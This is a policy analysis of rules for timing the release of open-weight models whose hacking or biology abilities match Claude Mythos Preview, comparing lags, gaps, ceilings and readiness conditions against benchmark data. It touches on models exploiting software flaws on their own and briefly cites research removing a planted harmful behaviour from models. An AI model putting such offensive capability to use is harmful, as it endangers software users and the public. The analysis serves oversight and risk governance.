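The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview is a good test case because it has a clear date of first appearance. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). In tests by AISI, the model exploited flaws on its own, a task that would take human professionals days.

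### The rules and the dates they give

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model whose hacking ability is C. As before, F(t) is the frontier's ability at date t, and O(t) is the ability of the best open-weight model at that date. The six rules allow publication under these conditions:

1. Fixed lag: C ≤ F(t − L). The model is no better than the frontier was L months ago.
2. Fixed gap: C ≤ F(t) − G. The model is at least G points below today's frontier.
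3. Open-frontier limit: C ≤ O(t). The model is no better than the best one people can already download.
4. Domain ceiling: C ≤ K. The model is below a fixed level of ability in one dangerous domain.
5. Readiness condition: D(t) ≥ D*. Defences, measured by D(t), have reached the level D* needed to withstand the model.
6. Combination: the model meets a minimum lag, a ceiling and a readiness condition.

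The table applies them to weights as good at hacking as Mythos Preview was in April.

| Rule | Earliest date | Data needed | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag of 12 months | 7 April 2027 | When a closed model first had the ability | A public institute that can test unreleased models |
| Gap of 8 points on Epoch AI's index | November 2026 at the latest | Current scores on one test | Whoever runs the test |
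| Open-frontier limit | 28 August or 4 November 2026 | Scores of the best open models after fine-tuning | The developer, checked by outside testers |
| Ceiling below automated exploit building | None | How much ability it takes to cause serious harm | A government advised by security experts |
| Readiness: 90% of the flaws Anthropic reported are patched | About July 2030 | Maintainers' patching records | A security agency such as CISA |
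| The lag, ceiling and readiness condition above | None | Everything its three parts need | A regulator that can refuse publication |

### Following the closed frontier

The April 2027 date is based on starting the lag when Anthropic's partners got access. If only public models count, the lag starts later. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) notes the argument that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in late April, equals Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. But GPT-5.5 was well behind on ExploitBench, so a regulator might start the lag in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5. A June start is also debatable, because Fable 5's filters block advanced hacking requests.

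With a four-month lag, the three starting points would allow publication from 7 August, late August or October. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 on 28 August, which would have broken the rule only under the October date.

Mythos Preview also improved after its announcement. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that AISI tested a newer version in May, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack that no model had finished before, in three of ten. A lag rule therefore has to specify which version set each level. Otherwise a developer could count the lag from the April date and publish weights as capable as the May version.

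Companies could exploit the starting date in other ways. A closed developer that wants to hold back open competitors could keep quiet about a new ability, so that the lag never starts. An open developer could claim that the lag started with an early demonstration that worked once in a hundred tries.

A fixed gap needs no starting date, but it depends heavily on which test is used. GPT-5.5's score of 158.2 on Epoch AI's index can represent the frontier of April 2026. With a gap of 8 points, a developer could publish a model that scored 158.2 once the frontier passed 166.2. According to Mantell and Stewart, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 had both scored 166 by 23 October, and two other models were ahead of them. The frontier had therefore probably passed 166.2 by then. It certainly had by November, when Fable 5.2 scored 174.

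The results are different on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent, and the leading American models averaged 76 per cent by July. A rule requiring a 15-point gap would have allowed the release of weights as good as Mythos Preview's about three months after its announcement, before any open developer had built such a model. A rule requiring a 45-point gap would never allow it, because frontier models would have to score 102 per cent. A developer would naturally argue for the test that put its own model furthest behind the frontier.

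### Following the open frontier

If every developer had obeyed an open-frontier limit since April, nobody could ever have published a model as good as Mythos Preview. The table can list dates only because Z.ai and Moonshot did not follow such a rule.

The date depends on which model counts as equivalent to Mythos Preview. In September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with similar capabilities had "now arrived", referring to GLM-5.3. But GLM-5.3 scored slightly lower than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, and Z.ai acknowledged that it was weaker at complete operations. A stricter regulator would have waited for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November.

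AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, which represents the closed frontier of June, and neither model completed AISI's hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap of four to seven months had broadly held, while downloadable models had become better at hacking. Open models can therefore become much more dangerous without getting closer to the frontier, and neither a lag nor a gap would prevent this.

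The open-frontier limit is the easiest of the six to apply, and Thinking Machines used something close to it for Inkling. Its weakness is that each release slightly above the limit raises it for the next. GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench differed by 3 points between two official tests, so a tester could easily mistake a model 3 points better than the open frontier for an equal one. Ten successive releases like this would raise the limit by 30 points, about the difference between the scores of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. A fixed baseline would slow this increase.

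### Ceilings, readiness and the combination

A ceiling sets no release date because it doesn't depend on time. If the government sets K below the ability to build complete exploits without human help, nobody may publish such a model until the government changes K. If it sets K above that ability, developers could have published in April. Choosing K requires a judgement about harm that tests alone cannot provide. Of the six rules, a ceiling also gives developers the strongest reason to hide what a model can do, since waiting alone will never make a model over the ceiling legal to publish. A developer could also publish two models that are each below the ceiling but exceed it when used together, such as one that finds flaws and one that turns them into attacks.

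Once somebody ignores the ceiling, it has the opposite problem from the open-frontier limit. After August, it would have stopped law-abiding developers from publishing models that added little to what criminals could already get from GLM-5.3.

The readiness date of July 2030 is calculated from Anthropic's figures. By 2 November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. Reaching 90 per cent would take another 3,949 patches, or 44 months at the recent pace of about 90 a month. A different measure would give a much earlier date. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox, which relied on fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. If the condition were that browser makers keep fixes private until they ship them, Mozilla could meet it within weeks, even with thousands of flaws in other software still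 unpatched.

A rising count of disclosed flaws is also hard to interpret, because it can mean that defenders are finding more of them or that software is in worse shape than anyone knew. In October 2026, so many critical flaws became public that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thought this was when the hacking risks of AI began to materialise, but that the strain on emergency response teams looked like "the system working". The share of devices running a fixed version within a week would be a better measure than the count of flaws, because patches protect people only once they are installed.

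The combination allows publication only once all of its parts do. Without the ceiling, that would be in July 2030, and the 12-month lag would make no difference. The lag matters when a readiness condition is easy to meet. If browser makers changed their practice by January 2027, the lag would still give testers until April to find dangers that the condition had missed.

Developers can use the waiting time to widen access in stages. Thinking Machines suggests giving vetted defenders early access, then letting some of them fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, and offering monitored public access before publishing the weights. Hosted fine-tuning gives users most of the benefits of open weights, but the developer can still watch for misuse and withdraw access. Thinking Machines stresses that these stages need not end in publication. It has not yet decided what evidence should move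 a model from one stage to the next, or how to measure readiness.

The combination's main weakness is that it can block a model long after an equivalent one is available. An exemption for models no better than existing open ones would fix this, but it would also let the limit gradually rise again. The exemption would be safer if independent testers had to confirm that a model was no better in any dangerous domain, even after fine-tuning, and if exempting it did not raise the limit for stronger models.

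### The same rules in biology

For biology, the closest equivalent to the Mythos Preview announcement came in July 2025, when OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as able to give novices meaningful help towards making known biological threats. This was a precaution and did not prove that the model had this ability. The table assumes that a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that has it.

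| Rule | Earliest date in biology | Why it differs from hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of 12 months | July 2026 | The ability appeared nine months earlier |
| Fixed gap | Possibly none | Scores on some tests are close to expert level |
| Open-frontier limit | Unknown | Public tests do not settle whether an open model has this ability |
| Ceiling | None, unless the developer removes the ability | Developers may be able to leave out dangerous knowledge |
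| Readiness condition | None in sight | Screening, vaccines and surveillance take years |
| Combination | None in sight | The readiness condition and ceiling both block it |

The fixed lag would have allowed the release of open-weight models with the biological ability nine months before those with the hacking ability. This is the wrong order, because defences against biological attacks take much longer to build. A regulator would need a far longer lag for biology, and even then could not count on anyone using the time to build defences.

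A rule that requires a fixed gap can fail for a different reason. If scores level off near the top of a biology test, no later model can score 8 points higher than today's best model, so the rule would never allow that model's release, even after ten years.

An open-frontier limit would depend on comparisons that are still rough. The non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks that could serve both research and misuse. These results suggest that the lag in biology may be short, but they don't show whether GLM-5.2 could help a novice finish the work in a laboratory.

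A ceiling suits biology better than hacking, because the worst possible harm from biology is much greater and developers may be able to keep a model below the ceiling without making it worse overall. Thinking Machines argues that much dangerous biological knowledge consists of specific findings, such as protocols, reagents and laboratory conditions, which a model learns from particular documents. In early studies, filtering these documents out of the training data lowered scores on tests of harmful ability and left unrelated abilities intact. But a capable model might work out some of what the developer removed. Users could also try to restore it by fine-tuning the model on published papers, so testers would have to try this before release.

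The decision-makers would also change. A software security agency can count patches, but judging a biological ceiling requires biologists and often secret intelligence about who is trying to make weapons.

### Two published proposals

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a tiered scheme that is closest to a set of domain ceilings. Most models could remain open. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer could let only vetted researchers download it, much as UK Biobank shares medical data with approved scientists. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. If no form of release is safe, the developer should not release the model.

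The scheme sets no lag in months and no numerical tiers. National AI safety institutes would set the thresholds and test methods, because formal international standards take too long. For biology and chemistry, Özcan and colleagues suggest that the institutes work with security agencies that hold classified data, or set up panels like the Scientific Advisory Board of the OPCW, the chemical weapons watchdog. They also want governments to build up defences, but do not make publication depend on a measured level of readiness.

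Under this scheme, weights as capable as Mythos Preview would have no publication date, though vetted researchers might be able to download them. Allowing downloads is risky for model weights. If one UK Biobank user leaks data, the harm falls mainly on the people in the data, whereas one leaked copy of a dangerous model could give any criminal its capabilities. The sandbox avoids this risk but gives researchers less freedom.

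Özcan and colleagues recognise that companies apply different standards. Anthropic said in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's open R1 model, updated that May, scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index. The index did not test for those risks, so the score does not show that R1 was as dangerous, but the comparison does show why thresholds need common tests. Zhang adds that government bodies have recognised restrictions on open release as one of the strongest possible safeguards, but that there is no clear way to impose them.

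Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose almost the opposite in *Position*. They want governments to require every company that releases a frontier model to publish a small "analog" version one to three months later. The analog would have 0.5 to 5 per cent of the original's parameters, or 5 to 50 billion for a trillion-parameter model. The company would train it on the same data and then distil the larger model into it.

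The lag is meant to give the company time to add safeguards to the full model and look for dangerous behaviour, while getting the small version to researchers early enough to guide oversight of the model that people are already using. If Mythos Preview's limited launch had counted as deployment, Anthropic would have had to publish a small version between 7 May and 7 July 2026. The three months are a deadline for publication, whereas a trailing-frontier policy sets a minimum wait.

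Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that computing and hosting would cost about $93,000 for a version with 8 billion parameters, roughly 0.1 per cent of the cost of training a frontier model. The proposal's benefit depends on whether safety methods developed on small models work on large ones. In one experiment they cite, researchers found a change to a small model's internal activity that switched off a planted harmful behaviour. When they transferred the change to larger models, the behaviour appeared less than 5 per cent of the time, down from nearly 100 per cent. But those models were only three to six times larger, and the proposal would need such methods to work on models 20 to 200 times larger.

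The size limit also might not prevent misuse. Upadhyay and colleagues say the small versions would lack the full abilities of the originals, but they also cite research in which compressing a model reduced its capability by less than 2 per cent. If that were true of hacking, a small version of Mythos Preview would be nearly as dangerous as the original and much easier to run. The proposal requires a security evaluation before release, which could detect the problem, but the three-month deadline leaves little time to fix a model that fails. A domain ceiling with no deadline would make the proposal safer.

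### Margins for error and later improvement

A limit needs a margin because testers can underestimate a model and users can improve it after release. If m allows for measurement error and u for later improvement, a developer may publish only when

C + m + u ≤ limit

GLM-5.2 shows how large the margin could be. It scored 24 per cent on the higher of its two official ExploitBench tests, which differed by 3 points. Z.ai then trained the same base model further to produce GLM-5.3, which scored 54 per cent, a gain of 30 points in about two months. With m at 3 and u at 30, GLM-5.2's adjusted score would have been 24 + 3 + 30 = 57 per cent, the same as Mythos Preview's score. A ceiling set just below Mythos Preview would therefore have blocked GLM-5.2, although its measured score was less than half of Mythos Preview's.

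A thirty-point margin is too large for most misusers, who do not have Z.ai's staff, methods or computers, but it may be realistic for a government or a rival company. The regulator therefore has to decide whose improvements the margin should cover.

Testing budgets also affect measured capability. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, based on how long each task takes a human expert. GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on 3.1-hour tasks. When the researchers gave it up to 10 million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed, that task length rose to 10.5 hours. The study also found that the task length the best models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget was worth about ten months of progress.

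Testing on too small a budget is a bigger problem for a capability ceiling than for a required lag behind closed models. If testers give an open model and a closed one the same small budget, they underestimate both, and the comparison may still be roughly right. A ceiling compares the open model with a fixed limit, so the underestimate isn't offset. The rule should therefore specify a testing budget that a serious attacker could afford.

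Developers can also measure part of the margin by fine-tuning the model themselves. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss measured more of the margin than Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling, because OpenAI both removed refusals and trained the model in dangerous skills.

Under a fixed lag, a margin measured in points translates into extra months of lag. On Epoch AI's index, a 4-point margin would add two months if the frontier gained 2 points a month, or about three months if it gained 1.3 points a month.

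### Separate limits and how often to revise them

A single limit on overall ability can miss a dangerous skill. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability but matched one from February 2026 at hacking. Under a rule requiring a five-month lag, it would have passed on overall ability and failed on hacking. A developer should have to pass in every dangerous domain, because a criminal can do harm with a model that is dangerous in only one.

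Hacking alone may need more than one limit. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5. It was much further behind at turning flaws into attacks. A regulator that tested only one of these skills could badly misjudge how far a model is behind the frontier.

How often to revise the limits depends on how fast the frontier moves, and forecasts of its speed have quickly gone out of date. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that frontier models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. An annual review would be too slow for hacking, because if task length doubles every 4.7 months, it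 grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with about 1.6-fold in three months.

Quarterly measurements would be a reasonable minimum, with an extra one whenever a new model does much better than its predecessors. This pace is feasible, since CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after the weights came out. Upadhyay and colleagues want regular reviews and trials of different lags and size limits, but do not suggest an interval.

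A government should raise a ceiling when defences have improved or when evidence shows that the harm requires more ability than previously thought, not every quarter just because models have improved. It should lower a ceiling when people find ways to do the same damage with a weaker model. Lowering a ceiling cannot recall weights that developers have already published, so it is safer to start with a low one.

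### When the frontier jumps or stalls

Under a fixed-gap rule, a sudden advance at the frontier immediately raises the limit for open models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart say Fable 5.2's score of 174 was higher than the earlier trend predicted. With a 15-point gap, its release would have raised the limit to 159, about the level of the best closed model in May.

A fixed lag avoids this but lets open models catch up with the closed frontier during a stall. A regulator could guard against both problems by requiring a lag and a gap together:

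C ≤ the lower of F(t − L) and F(t) − G

The lag still gives defenders L months after a jump, and the gap keeps the best closed model ahead during a stall. But a long stall, or an agreement among closed developers to pause, would freeze open models too. The regulator could limit this by dropping the gap requirement in any domain where defences had met their readiness condition, because defenders there would no longer depend on having the stronger model.
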